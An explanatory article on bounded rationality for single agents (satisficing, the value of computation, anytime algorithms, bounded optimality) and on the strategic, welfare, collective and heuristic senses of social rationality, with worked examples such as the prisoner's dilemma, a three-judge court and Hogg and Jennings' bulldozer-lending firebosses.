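# Social rationality for bounded, non-omniscient agents, and how it differs from individual bounded rationality

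## What is bounded rationality for a single agent?

Bounded rationality is rational choice under limits of information, time, memory and computing power. These limits apply to every real agent, meaning anything that chooses actions based on what it perceives, such as a person, firm, robot or program. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, as shorthand for his case against the perfectly rational decision-maker of economic theory. Psychologists have since used the idea to describe how people decide, while computer scientists have mostly used it to work out how a limited agent should decide. Most of the computer scientists' theory concerns one agent facing a problem that involves no other deliberating agents. Social rationality, which means acting well among other agents, applies the same tools to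 settings where the others also deliberate and have limits.

### Omniscience, free reasoning and limits

Theories of rationality have never required an agent to be omniscient, that is, to know the actual outcome of every action. Under the standard theory, expected-utility theory, the agent gives each possible outcome a probability and a utility (a number for how good the outcome is) and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. A walker who leaves the umbrella at home on a 2 percent chance of rain, and gets soaked, chose well but had bad luck. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian noted that the average is calculated from the agent's own beliefs, so "perfect rationality does not require omniscience."

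Expected-utility theory assumes that reasoning is perfect and takes no time or effort. An agent that satisfies its axioms is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical and mathematical consequence of what it knows. Suppose someone sells tickets on the billionth decimal digit of pi. A ticket costs 50 cents and pays 10 dollars if the digit is a 7. No chance is involved, since the definition of pi already settles the digit. The axioms of probability give every mathematical truth probability 1 and every mathematical falsehood probability 0, so an agent that obeys them is already certain whether the digit is a 7. A sensible person without a computer would put the probability of a 7 at one in ten, value the ticket at a dollar and buy it. This violates the axioms, but it is hard to say what the person did wrong.

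Trying harder does not close the gap. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* retells an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak: for someone with only 140 logically independent beliefs, a full check for consistency would occupy a very fast supercomputer for 20 billion years. (The entry describes the work as comparing pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs; its 43-digit figure matches the 2^140 rows of a truth table.)

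The encyclopedia points out that many philosophers treat the ideal reasoner as the final standard, whereas physicists who start with a frictionless plane go on to add friction. Defenders of the ideal compare it to that plane, as a simplification that real reasoners should approach as closely as they can. But the ideal gives an agent with a deadline no advice about when to stop thinking. Russell and Subramanian's example is a chess program that reasons flawlessly but takes 10^50 times too long to find the right move, so it loses every game on time. Theories of bounded rationality are attempts to work out what such an agent should do instead.

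### Good enough: Simon's satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed that a limited agent sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, and stops when it finds one. The dividing line is the agent's "aspiration level", and the procedure became known as satisficing. Simon's example is a house seller who regards 15,000 dollars as an acceptable price. One objection is that a rational seller should care that 25,000 is better than 16,000. One of Simon's replies is that the seller needs an acceptance price because offers often arrive one at a time, and each must be accepted or refused before the next is seen.

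Simon tried the method on two middle-game chess positions. There are about 10^24 legal lines of play over the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. By searching only for moves that led to clearly won positions, Simon cut the number of lines examined to fewer than 100. This works only if a fair share of the winning positions can be recognised as winning, which is true in chess but may not be true elsewhere.

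Two decades later, Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* drew the distinction that underlies this work. Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals, given the circumstances. It is procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation." For example, the problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements has one substantively rational answer, which is the same for everyone. The procedural question is how to find it. The travelling-salesman problem (finding the shortest route through many cities) also has a best answer, but no computer can check every route when there are many cities, so a useful theory has to rank methods for finding good routes. Simon added that an omniscient being would not face procedural questions, because it would see the consequences of its premises immediately.

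Satisficing doesn't specify how to set the aspiration level. If the level is too low, the agent accepts the first mediocre option it finds, and if it is too high, the agent never stops searching. Russell and Subramanian grant that one can calculate the optimal level for certain problems, but object that Simon's approach never became a general account of how to build a limited agent.

### Putting a price on thought

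The statistician I. J. Good instead kept the maximizing. He called ordinary expected-utility maximization "type I" rationality. Type II rationality, in the definition that Russell and Subramanian quote, is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs." Simon agreed that one can always add a cost of computation and solve for the best stopping point, but he thought this obscured the real change, from describing the best answer to devising workable procedures.

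Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the type II idea into something a program could use. Their theory treats each computation as an action with a value:

value of a computation = expected utility of the action chosen after computing − expected utility of the action the agent would choose now − cost of computing

The agent judges both actions by the beliefs it will have after the computation, averaged over the results it might get. It runs the computation with the highest value, and when none has a positive value, it stops and acts. Choosing computations this way is called metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning.

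In the example of the ticket on pi, a buyer who doesn't compute the digit pays 50 cents for a one-in-ten chance of 10 dollars, an expected profit of 50 cents. A buyer who computes the digit first would buy the ticket only if the digit was a 7, which saves 50 cents with probability 0.9. The computation is therefore worth 45 cents. The buyer should run the computer if doing so costs less than that, and buy the ticket without computing if it costs more.

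A second example has several computations in competition. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, describe a robot that may dig at one of three sites or not dig at all. Not digging is worth 1. Gold at site A is worth 5 and has a probability of 1/8; silver at B is worth 3, with probability 1/2; copper at C is worth 2, also with probability 1/2. An empty hole is worth 0. With no further thought the robot should dig at B, for an expected 1.5. It can also test a site first. The tests at B and C are perfect, and the one at A is right 14 times in 15. The same mathematics covers a physical test and a stretch of computation, as Conitzer and Sandholm stress, because either one simply changes what the agent believes about its options. Suppose the robot has time for one test, and time has a price:

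| Test | Units of time | Expected utility with test | Gain over 1.5 | Net value at 0.1 per unit | Net value at 0.2 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold at A | 2 | 1.82 | 0.32 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Silver at B | 3 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Copper at C | 2 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.15 |

The robot should test B if the deduction for testing is the lower one, and dig at once if it is the higher one. If it tests B and finds silver, testing C becomes worthless, however small the deduction. A computation has value only if it could change the robot's choice, and the robot would still dig at B for silver (3) even if it knew that C held copper (2).

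The table covers only one step ahead, which can mislead because two computations may each be useless alone but decisive together. The full definition in *Learning to select computations* (2017) is the improvement from running a computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computations run. With five units of time, the robot's best plan is to test B first, then A if there is silver and C if there is not. This plan raises its expected utility to about 2.28, before subtracting anything for time.

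Engineers now apply the same reasoning to AI agents built on language models. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, weighs how much model reasoning, tool use, evidence-gathering and checking each contribute to the task against the delay each adds. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues more broadly that such an agent is always choosing how much computation, money and human attention to use in making decisions.

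### Algorithms that can stop at any moment

Subtracting a penalty for time from a benefit is valid only when the penalty can be separated from the rest of the problem, a condition that *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics* (2011) states in its account of the theory. A deadline violates this condition because delay carries no penalty until the deadline, after which no answer has any value.

An agent in this position benefits from an anytime algorithm, which it can interrupt at any moment and which gives better answers the longer it runs. Many chess programs, for example, search one move deep, then two, then three, always keeping the best move found so far. An anytime algorithm's performance profile describes how its answers improve with running time, usually averaged over many problems.

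Russell and Subramanian give an example of an agent with three decision procedures. The first takes 2 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds for 0.7. If the agent runs them in that order, they finish at 2, 7 and 14 seconds, and the profile steps up at each of those times. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds. The probability is 0.2 that it comes before the agent has any answer, 0.5 that it comes when the agent has only the first answer, and 0.3 that it comes when the agent has the second. The expected quality of the sequence is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The third procedure adds nothing because it finishes after the latest possible deadline.

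### Deciding how long to decide

Metareasoning is itself reasoning that takes time. An agent that works out the value of each computation before running it should, by the same logic, first work out whether doing so is worthwhile, which starts a regress with no natural end.

This difficulty is practical as well as philosophical. Conitzer and Sandholm imagine a newspaper company that has five hours of computing to divide among three cities, where it wants to improve its delivery routes. They prove that dividing the time optimally is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. This holds even if the company can predict perfectly what each hour of computing will yield. The problem becomes easy if every extra hour yields less than the one before, but many algorithms make slow progress at first. Deciding which of several actions to evaluate first is at least as hard. *Computing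 the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) concludes that perfect metareasoning will probably do worse than none in many settings, since a good reasoner reaches the same solution without the overhead. Some metareasoning can still do better than either extreme, but the type II standard doesn't determine how much is best, because it ranks the possible deliberations for a decision and leaves out the work of choosing among them.

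Russell and Subramanian get out of the regress by changing what the theory optimizes. A designer does not directly control an agent's actions or its deliberations, they observe, only its program. So let M be a machine, L(M) the set of all programs that M can run, and E the environments the agent may face, each with its probability. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l in those environments. Then:

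bounded-optimal program = the l in L(M) for which V(l, M, E) is highest

The perfectly rational agent maximizes over every conceivable mapping from perceptions to actions, including mappings that no program on the machine could carry out in time. Bounded optimality requires only the best program the machine can run. One example is tournament chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory. The memory could hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results. That program may estimate the value of its computations, follow fixed rules, or rely on plans so that it doesn't have to think again. Any metareasoning it does uses up its own clock time, and V already includes the consequences, so no further level of reasoning is needed to judge whether the thinking was worthwhile.

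Of the three timed procedures, the 7-second one gives the best answer, but running it alone scores only 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Running only the 5-second procedure scores 0.25, the same as running the full sequence, and no order scores higher. The best program depends on the environment as well as the machine. If the agent had known that the deadline would fall at exactly ten seconds, the 7-second procedure would have been the right choice.

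Bounded optimality is best understood as a definition of success. It removes the regress from the agent's own task, but someone, or some earlier process of learning or evolution, still has to find the program, and nobody can search 2^(2^26) candidates. Russell and Subramanian construct provably optimal programs only for simple cases, such as a mail-sorting machine that must route each letter before the next arrives. They also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on hard enough problems, it matches the best program when its own machine is faster by some constant factor. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) survey the field in *(Ir)rationality in AI* and judge bounded optimality the best framework available, though often difficult to attain.

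### What the solitary agent can take for granted

Every gain in the digging robot's table was positive before the deduction for time. This is an instance of a result Good proved in 1967, that an agent who maximizes expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument back to Hosiasson in 1931 and to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. The argument is that after looking, the agent can always do what it would have done anyway, and sometimes it will find a better option. Looking can still lead to a worse outcome. If the gold test gives a false positive, the robot digs an empty hole at A and misses the silver at B. But the robot allowed for false positives when it valued the test, and it still expected to gain on average.

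According to Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, the theorem assumes that the agent is sure it will maximize expected utility later, that its preferences stay the same, and that it updates its probabilities by the standard rule. Wheeler argues that the principle can fail even for a lone agent if its beliefs are ranges of probability instead of single numbers. Extending the theorem from evidence to computation requires another assumption, because a logically omniscient agent has nothing to learn by computing. The limited agent must hold coherent probabilities about what its own computations will show, as the robot does about its tests. Under that assumption, a coherent single agent never expects a free computation to harm it.

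The solitary agent's environment also does not react to how the agent thinks. In Russell and Subramanian's model, the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the agent's action. Reasoning affects the world only through which actions the agent takes and when, so two programs that produce the same actions at the same times get the same score, however differently they reason. This assumption is reasonable for a mail sorter, but less so when the environment contains agents that try to predict the program, or programs that can read it.

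### When the best choice depends on someone else's

Simon recounts how Cournot, in the nineteenth century, found that maximizing profit was not a well-defined aim in a market with only a few producers. How much one firm should produce depends on how much the others produce, and they face the same question. Simon called this problem the "permanent and ineradicable scandal of economic theory." Cournot proposed that each firm take its rivals' output as fixed and maximize its own profit on that assumption.

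In game theory, the mathematics of such situations, an agent's best response is the choice that serves it best given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and a game may have several equilibria.

Arguments about what agents will do in a game often assume common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is a much stronger condition than everyone knowing it. Suppose one colleague emails another the place of a meeting. Both soon know the place, but the sender can't tell whether the other has read the message. If the other replies, the sender can tell, but the replier doesn't know whether the reply arrived. If they had been in the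 same room, saying the place aloud would have made it common knowledge.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a game in which sound individual choices lead to a bad joint result. Two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In each cell of the table, the first number is agent 1's payoff and the second is agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
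|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | −5, 5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, −5 | −3, −3 |

If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets −3 by defecting and −5 by cooperating. Defection is the best response either way, and the same holds for agent 2. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although it leaves each agent 6 points worse off than mutual cooperation would.

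## What does it mean to be rational in a social setting?

Whether two agents that both defect in the prisoner's dilemma are socially rational depends on what the term means. Researchers use it in at least four senses:

| Sense | Definition | What is rational or irrational | Test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Serving one's own goals well in a world with other agents | An individual agent | The prisoner's dilemma |
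| Welfare | Choosing by the good of the group as well as one's own | An individual agent | Borrowing a neighbour's bulldozer during a fire |
| Collective | Reaching judgments and decisions, as a group, that fit together | The group | Three judges voting on a breach of contract |
| Heuristic | Using simple rules suited to social situations that nobody can fully model | A rule, relative to the situations where people use it | Responding to an unfair offer |

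Most authors use "social rationality" for whichever sense they mean, so the four names are only labels. In the strategic sense, the two defectors acted rationally. In the welfare sense, an agent that counts the other's payoff equally with its own should have cooperated. In the collective sense, the pair acted irrationally because it produced the lowest total payoff. In the heuristic sense, the defectors' rationality depends on whether "always defect" suits the encounters they usually have.

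### Serving one's own goals among others

The strategic sense is the closest to individual rationality, but other agents make success harder to define. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, study agents that play the same game many times without knowing each other's payoffs. They call a population socially intelligent if each member is consistent and any two members are compatible. A member is consistent if, over the whole run, it does nearly as well as it would have done by repeating the best single action against its partner's actual moves. Two members are compatible if together they do nearly as well as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats for both of them.

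A game in which two agents try to match each other's choice shows why consistency is not enough:

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both agents choose B in every round. Either would have got 0 by choosing A while the other kept choosing B, so both are consistent. They are not compatible, because each would get 2 if both chose A.

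The two conditions together do not require cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Two permanent defectors satisfy both, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Two permanent cooperators fail the consistency test, because each would have scored 5 a round instead of 3 by defecting while the other cooperated. The test holds the partner's moves fixed, so it does not account for the likelihood that the partner would have stopped cooperating.

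Compatibility is a property of pairs of agents, so it has no counterpart in the single-agent theory. Agents in a population might start every encounter with a "handshake", an agreed series of moves that signal what they want. An equally capable outsider may still fail to cooperate with them because it doesn't know the handshake. Loftin and colleagues show that the two conditions alone cannot guarantee success with an unfamiliar population, so they have the newcomer learn by watching its members play each other.

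### The panel of 1997

Panelists at a 1997 British workshop on multi-agent systems were asked whether the field needed a theory of social rationality. They were the economist Ken Binmore, the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, and the computer scientists James Doran and Michael Wooldridge. *Rationality in Multi-Agent Systems* (Binmore, Castelfranchi and colleagues, 1998) contains three questions with answers from everyone but Wooldridge.

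One question was how to account for limited resources. Binmore replied that economists model agents as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states, and penalize them for complexity. Castelfranchi listed Simon's theory and anytime algorithms among the available tools, and added that an agent should consider only the goals that its present situation activates. Doran saw a hard choice between realism and tractable mathematics.

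The panelists disagreed more sharply about the sociologist Émile Durkheim's claim that societies have properties nobody can explain by examining their members. If he was right, a theory of individual rational action might not be enough to build good multi-agent systems.

Binmore thought Durkheim "hopelessly wrong." He argued that the properties that impressed Durkheim are conventions by which a society settles on one of the many equilibria of its "Game of Life", and that nobody can say what an equilibrium is without a theory of individual choice. In the matching game, such a theory identifies A–A and B–B as equilibria, but it does not explain why one population plays A and another, with the same payoffs and abilities, plays B. Binmore's explanation is that a society learns from historical experience which equilibrium to play, so a reduction to individuals must include their shared history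 as well as their rationality.

Doran agreed that individual rationality was insufficient but did not want a theory of social rationality either, arguing that it would build in an elusive and perhaps ethnocentric idea of what is rational. Doran preferred to experiment with artificial societies of simple programs and find out which concepts, such as role, norm and collective ideology, best predicted what happened. This approach is reasonable for explaining societies but less helpful to a designer, who has to decide what counts as a good result before choosing between two programs. Doran accepted this in answer to another question, saying that how an agent should represent its society depends partly on whether the aim is the well-being of individuals or of the whole.

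Castelfranchi separated rationality from motives, arguing that decision theory is an "empty shell" that picks the best action for whatever goals the agent has. It doesn't favour money over art, or selfishness over altruism. Economists know this but tend to forget it, and then assume that agents are selfish when they apply the theory. Castelfranchi added that whether an agent is selfish or altruistic is independent of whether it is ideal or bounded. An agent with unlimited computing power could be either selfish or altruistic, and so could a very limited one.

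The panel's last question contrasted Margaret Thatcher's remark that there is no such thing as society with J. B. Priestley's view that "we are members of one body." Binmore rejected both. He argued that Thatcher overlooked the equilibrium that defines a society, and that Priestley's society would need its members to be saints, because only arrangements that suit people's incentives last. Castelfranchi said agents can be made to serve a collective interest either by changing their incentives, for example by taxing pollution, or by giving them social motives through upbringing or design. Binmore's objection to Priestley is weaker for artificial agents when one designer controls them all and can choose their motives, but it applies again when agents from different designers interact.

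### Can a utility function absorb social concern?

If rationality is silent about motives, the welfare sense may not need a theory of its own. The reductionist argument for this conclusion runs as follows:

1. Expected-utility theory sets no limits on what an agent may care about.
2. A designer can therefore write any concern for others into the agent's utility function.
3. The standards of bounded rationality apply to an agent with any utility function.
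4. So those standards already cover agents that care about others, and nothing new is needed.

The prisoner's dilemma seems to support this. If each agent adds the other's payoff to its own, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each, mutual defection −6, and the two mixed outcomes 0. Cooperation is then the best response whatever the other agent does, so ordinary individual rationality leads both to cooperate.

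Archibald, Stirling and Nokleby (2008), in *Socially Rational Models for Autonomous Agents*, object to the second premise. They point out that agents in standard game theory form their preferences before they interact, whereas a social agent should be able to adjust its preferences to those of others. Suppose one partner chooses the colour of a car and the other chooses the model. The first puts a weight of 0.75 on red and 0.25 on green. The second puts 0.8 on a convertible if the first wants red, but only 0.4 if the first wants green, with the rest going to a sedan. The second partner's overall weight on a convertible is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. The pair's highest-ranked choice is a red convertible, at 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Archibald and colleagues prove that, under their axioms, preferences of this kind must combine by the same arithmetic as probabilities. A reductionist can answer that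 a utility function may also depend on facts about other agents, including what they want. The example therefore counts only against utility functions fixed without knowledge of the partner.

The computation that reasoning requires is a more serious difficulty. Hogg and Jennings (2001), in *Socially Intelligent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents*, simulate a park in which several "firebosses" each protect one region with a few bulldozers. A fireboss with a fire can ask to borrow a neighbour's bulldozer. The loan would save land in the borrower's region but leave the neighbour's region exposed if a fire started there too. A fireboss that is rational in the welfare sense considers both effects, which Hogg and Jennings combine in a weighted sum. They acknowledge that everything could go into "a single, amorphous utility function", but object that this hides how and why the agent reasons.

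Most of the fireboss's work is estimation. It has to estimate the chance of a fire in each neighbour's region and the damage that a missing bulldozer would do. It doesn't know the neighbours' utility functions, so it must approximate them from past dealings. Hogg and Jennings consider this feasible with tens of agents, but in most cases it would take too much computation with hundreds or thousands. They want the agent to control the amount of computation by considering more or fewer of its acquaintances, much as a metareasoning agent controls how long it thinks. An agent's motives and limits are independent by definition, as Castelfranchi argued, but in practice an agent that cares about more agents has more to compute.

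David, Sichman and Coelho (1999), in *On being responsible*, prefer that agents adopt one another's goals rather than calculate one another's utilities. They think it is easier to see that an action helps many agents reach their goals than to find the action that maximizes everyone's utility. But they admit that reasoning about who has adopted whose goals is also computationally hard, so it remains to be shown that their approach requires less computation.

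All of this is compatible with the reductionist argument as an account of success. Deciding how many neighbours to consider is a form of metareasoning, and the best program for the fireboss is still the one with the highest expected utility, provided the utility function includes the neighbours. But the argument covers only what Simon calls substantive rationality, not procedural rationality. A designer who accepts it still has to decide whose interests the agent should estimate, how precisely, and when it should stop.

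### Simple rules for social situations

The heuristic sense of social rationality starts from the procedure people use to make decisions. Hertwig and Herzog (2009), in *Fast and Frugal Heuristics*, criticise economists for a "repair program" that adds emotions and norms to the utility function whenever people fail to behave selfishly. They propose instead to describe the simple rules that people actually use. On their view, a rule is rational or irrational only in relation to the environment where people use it. The Center for Adaptive Behavior and Cognition, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's research group in Berlin, adds that social environments introduce further goals, such as making a choice that people can defend to others or that creates a consensus.

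In the ultimatum game, the main test case, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but many people reject low offers. Some economists explain this by saying that people can dislike inequality enough to give up money to avoid it. But people accept low offers more readily from a computer than from a person, so the inequality of the outcome cannot be the whole explanation.

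Hertwig and Herzog describe a rule called the status tree, for a version in which the proposer must choose between two fixed splits. Suppose the responder gets 3 and the proposer 5 under one split, and 2 and 8 under the other. The responder asks up to three questions:

1. Is my share more than zero? If not, reject.
2. Is it at least as large as the proposer's? If so, accept.
3. Is it at least as large as my share in the split that the proposer turned down? If so, accept; otherwise reject.

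A responder offered 3 accepts at the last question because the alternative was 2. A responder offered 2 rejects because the proposer could have given 3. The rule also implies that accepting at the last question should take longer than accepting at the second, and in an experiment it did. A utility function assigns values to outcomes and doesn't predict this difference in time. The experiment is evidence of how people decide, but not that they decide well. A responder who rejects the offer gives up 2, and response times cannot show whether a habit of rejecting such offers benefits people in the situations where they have it.

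A rule can also have consequences that its user does not intend. Parents who divide their time equally among the children at home can still give one child less time over the whole of childhood. Suppose they have one unit of time to give each year and three children, born three years apart, who each leave home at 18. The eldest and the youngest each get 8.5 units, and the middle child gets 7, because the middle child never has the parents alone. Hertwig and Herzog report evidence of this pattern in real families.

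Hertwig and Herzog argue that social life calls for simpler reasoning than the physical world does, although many researchers assume the opposite because social life is more complicated. The less predictable an environment is, the more a complicated method mistakes noise for pattern. On 20 real-world datasets, a rule that chooses between two options using the first clue that distinguishes them predicted correctly 71 percent of the time, against 68 percent for multiple regression, a standard statistical method that combines all the clues. But the choice of method could not affect the outcomes in these datasets. Other agents can notice a simple rule and exploit it, so the result supports simple rules for noisy environments more than for strategic ones.

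### When the group is the agent

The matching game poses a different problem for the reductionist argument, because making the agents unselfish does not settle which option they should choose. If each agent adds the other's payoff to its own, the 2s become 4s, the 1s become 2s, and both equilibria remain. Each agent still has reason to choose A only if it expects the other to choose A, and the other is in the same position. Colman and Gold (2017), in *Team reasoning*, hold that orthodox game theory therefore cannot explain the choice of A, which seems obvious to people. Their solution is team reasoning, in which each agent works out what would be best for the group and then does its part.

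Giving each agent a utility of 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise would reproduce the answer but not explain it, because the designer has to know the answer before writing the utilities. The same method can reproduce the predictions of any theory, by giving everyone a utility of 1 if all do what the theory predicts and 0 if not.

Team reasoning still takes place in individual minds. In the collective sense, the group itself has judgments, and one can ask whether those judgments are rational. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses the example of a three-judge court that must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

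| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each judge is consistent, but by majority vote on each question, the court holds that there was a contract and a breach, and yet that the defendant is not liable. This inconsistency is called the discursive dilemma. Three judges with unlimited time and perfect logic could vote in exactly this way, so the dilemma does not come from limited thinking.

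List and Pettit prove that no method of combining judgments, whether majority voting or any other, can satisfy all of the following conditions. The method must work for every combination of rational individual views, treat all members alike, and treat all propositions alike. Its results must also be consistent, settle every question, and include whatever follows logically from them.

The case of the three judges shows why. If a method treats all members alike and all propositions alike, its verdict on a proposition can depend only on how many judges accept it. Two judges accept that there was a contract, two that there was a breach, and two that there was not both. The court must therefore accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory. If the court rejects all three, it has rejected "not both", so it must accept "both" to settle the question. But "both" implies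 that there was a contract, which the court has rejected.

A group can avoid this inconsistency only by giving something up. It can let one member decide, or require unanimity and leave many questions open. It can also vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from the results, which would make the defendant liable. That procedure can commit a group to a decision that every member opposes. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Different majorities accept that the danger is serious, that the device would work, and that the loss of pay is bearable. No employee accepts all three premises, so all of them oppose the sacrifice, but voting on the premises would commit them to it.

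If the court votes on the premises, judge 1 can prevent a finding of liability by voting, insincerely, that there was no contract. A rule that makes the group collectively rational may therefore give strategically rational members a reason to misreport their views.

Most questions about how limited agents should deal with one another concern the strategic sense of social rationality, such as whether more thinking can harm an agent, which program does best among other programs, and whether agents can predict or trust one another. The welfare sense covers how much weight an agent should give to others' interests and when cooperating agents should stop thinking and act. The heuristic sense covers norms and conventions that spare agents the work of deliberating. The collective sense applies when agents must act on a shared judgment.

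## How should a bounded agent weigh the interests of others?

An agent that is rational in the welfare sense counts other agents' interests along with its own, and working out those interests takes time. Hogg and Jennings (1997) were among the first to treat these two problems together, in *Socially Rational Agents*. They proposed that an agent should balance its own needs against those of the whole system, with the right balance depending on the agent's resources. The example of firebosses who borrow one another's bulldozers comes from this line of research, which began as an attempt to extend computer scientist Allen Newell's theory of single agents.

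### From the knowledge level to the social level

Engineers describe the same computer at several levels, such as circuits, logic and programs, and a programmer can work at one level without understanding those below it. In 1981 Newell proposed a level above the program, the knowledge level, which describes an agent only by its goals, its possible actions and what it knows. The law of behaviour at this level, the principle of rationality, is that an agent will select an action if it knows the action will achieve one of its goals. People reason this way when they expect a friend to turn up at a restaurant because the friend knows where it is and has promised to come. They don't need to know how the friend's brain works. Newell put no limit on how much an agent can know, and offered the knowledge level only as an approximation.

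Jennings and Campos (1997), in *Towards a social level characterisation of socially responsible agents*, added a higher, social level for describing groups of agents. The law at this level is the principle of social rationality. In the wording that David and colleagues quote, a member of a responsible society "may select" an action "whose joint benefit is greater than its joint loss." Joint benefit combines benefit to the agent with benefit to the whole system.

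This agent *may* select the action, whereas Newell's *will*. The principle therefore permits every action that does more good than harm, but gives no basis for choosing among them. A fireboss may borrow a bulldozer that saves 10 hectares but loses the lender 9, even if another neighbour could lend one and lose only 2.

Jennings and Campos report that their agents performed well both individually and as a system. In *Socially Responsible Decision Making by Autonomous Agents* (1999), Kalenka and Jennings tested a principle of this kind on agents that unload lorries at a warehouse. Hogg and Jennings object that this work leaves out the agents' limited resources and cannot handle an agent that belongs to several groups.

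### Borrowing a bulldozer

Hogg and Jennings replace the permission with a score, and the agent picks the action that scores highest:

score of an action = own weight × own utility + social weight × sum of the other agents' estimated utilities

Suppose a fire breaks out in region A, whose fireboss has two bulldozers and could ask B or C for a third. (The figures are invented, but the considerations come from Hogg and Jennings.) B is closer, so its bulldozer would save 20 hectares of A's land, while C's would save 16. A thinks each neighbour would agree with probability 0.75. If the neighbour refuses, A loses 4 hectares to the delay. Asking B is therefore worth 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 4 = 14 hectares to A, and asking C is worth 11.

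The lender loses an extra 40 hectares if a fire starts in its own region while the bulldozer is away. A estimates the probability of such a fire at 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C. If A asks B, B's expected loss is therefore 0.75 × 0.4 × 40 = 12 hectares. If A asks C, C's expected loss is 6 hectares. The table shows each option's score under the five attitudes that Hogg and Jennings tested, with "fight alone" set to zero.

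| Attitude | Own weight : social weight | Ask B | Ask C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 : 0 | 14 | 11 | Ask B |
| Selfish tendency | 0.75 : 0.25 | 7.5 | 6.75 | Ask B |
| Balanced | 0.5 : 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | Ask C |
| Social tendency | 0.25 : 0.75 | −5.5 | −1.75 | Fight alone |
| Selfless | 0 : 1 | −12 | −6 | Fight alone |

Asking C is best for the park because it saves a net 5 hectares, compared with 2 for asking B, but only the balanced fireboss asks C. A fireboss with a social tendency gives each hectare its neighbour loses three times the weight of one of its own, so it passes up a loan that would have done more good than harm.

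### The fire-fighting experiments

*Variable Sociability in Agent-Based Decision Making* (Hogg and Jennings, 1999) compared the five attitudes in a fire-fighting simulation called Phoenix. Six firebosses had one, two or three bulldozers each, and no single fire required more than three. Each run had between two and six fires, and results for each setting were averaged over 12 random runs. Hogg and Jennings measured the land lost by one sample fireboss and by the whole park. They also varied how fast the firebosses made decisions, and they report that this gave similar results.

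In the first experiments, all six firebosses had the same attitude. When bulldozers were scarce, selfish firebosses did badly because they wasted time asking neighbours who never lent. Balanced firebosses lost the least land across the park. Selfless firebosses did better than selfish ones but worse than balanced ones, because they missed the chance to borrow bulldozers their neighbours could spare. The differences shrank when bulldozers were plentiful.

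Firebosses with a social tendency generally did well for the park, but to Hogg and Jennings' surprise, the sample fireboss did very badly when bulldozers were scarce. They suggest that an extra bulldozer became so valuable that these firebosses asked for one despite their concern for others, and that their neighbours refused because they would lose too much by lending one.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the weights. A fireboss with a social tendency should ask less readily than a balanced one, as in the table, and lend more readily. The method of measurement may be part of the explanation. The park's loss is the sum of the six firebosses' losses, so an attitude cannot be bad for all six and good for the park. Either the sample fireboss lost more than its share, or the attitude was also bad for the park when bulldozers were scarce.

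Hogg and Jennings then made about 25, 50 or 75 percent of the six firebosses selfish. Both selfless and balanced firebosses lost more land as the selfish share grew, but the selfless ones' losses grew faster because they lent to anyone who asked. Cesta, Miceli and Rizzo had already studied the harm exploiters do, in *Effects of different interaction attitudes on a multi-agent system performance* (1996). Hogg and Jennings note that in those experiments too, exploiters did more damage when resources were short.

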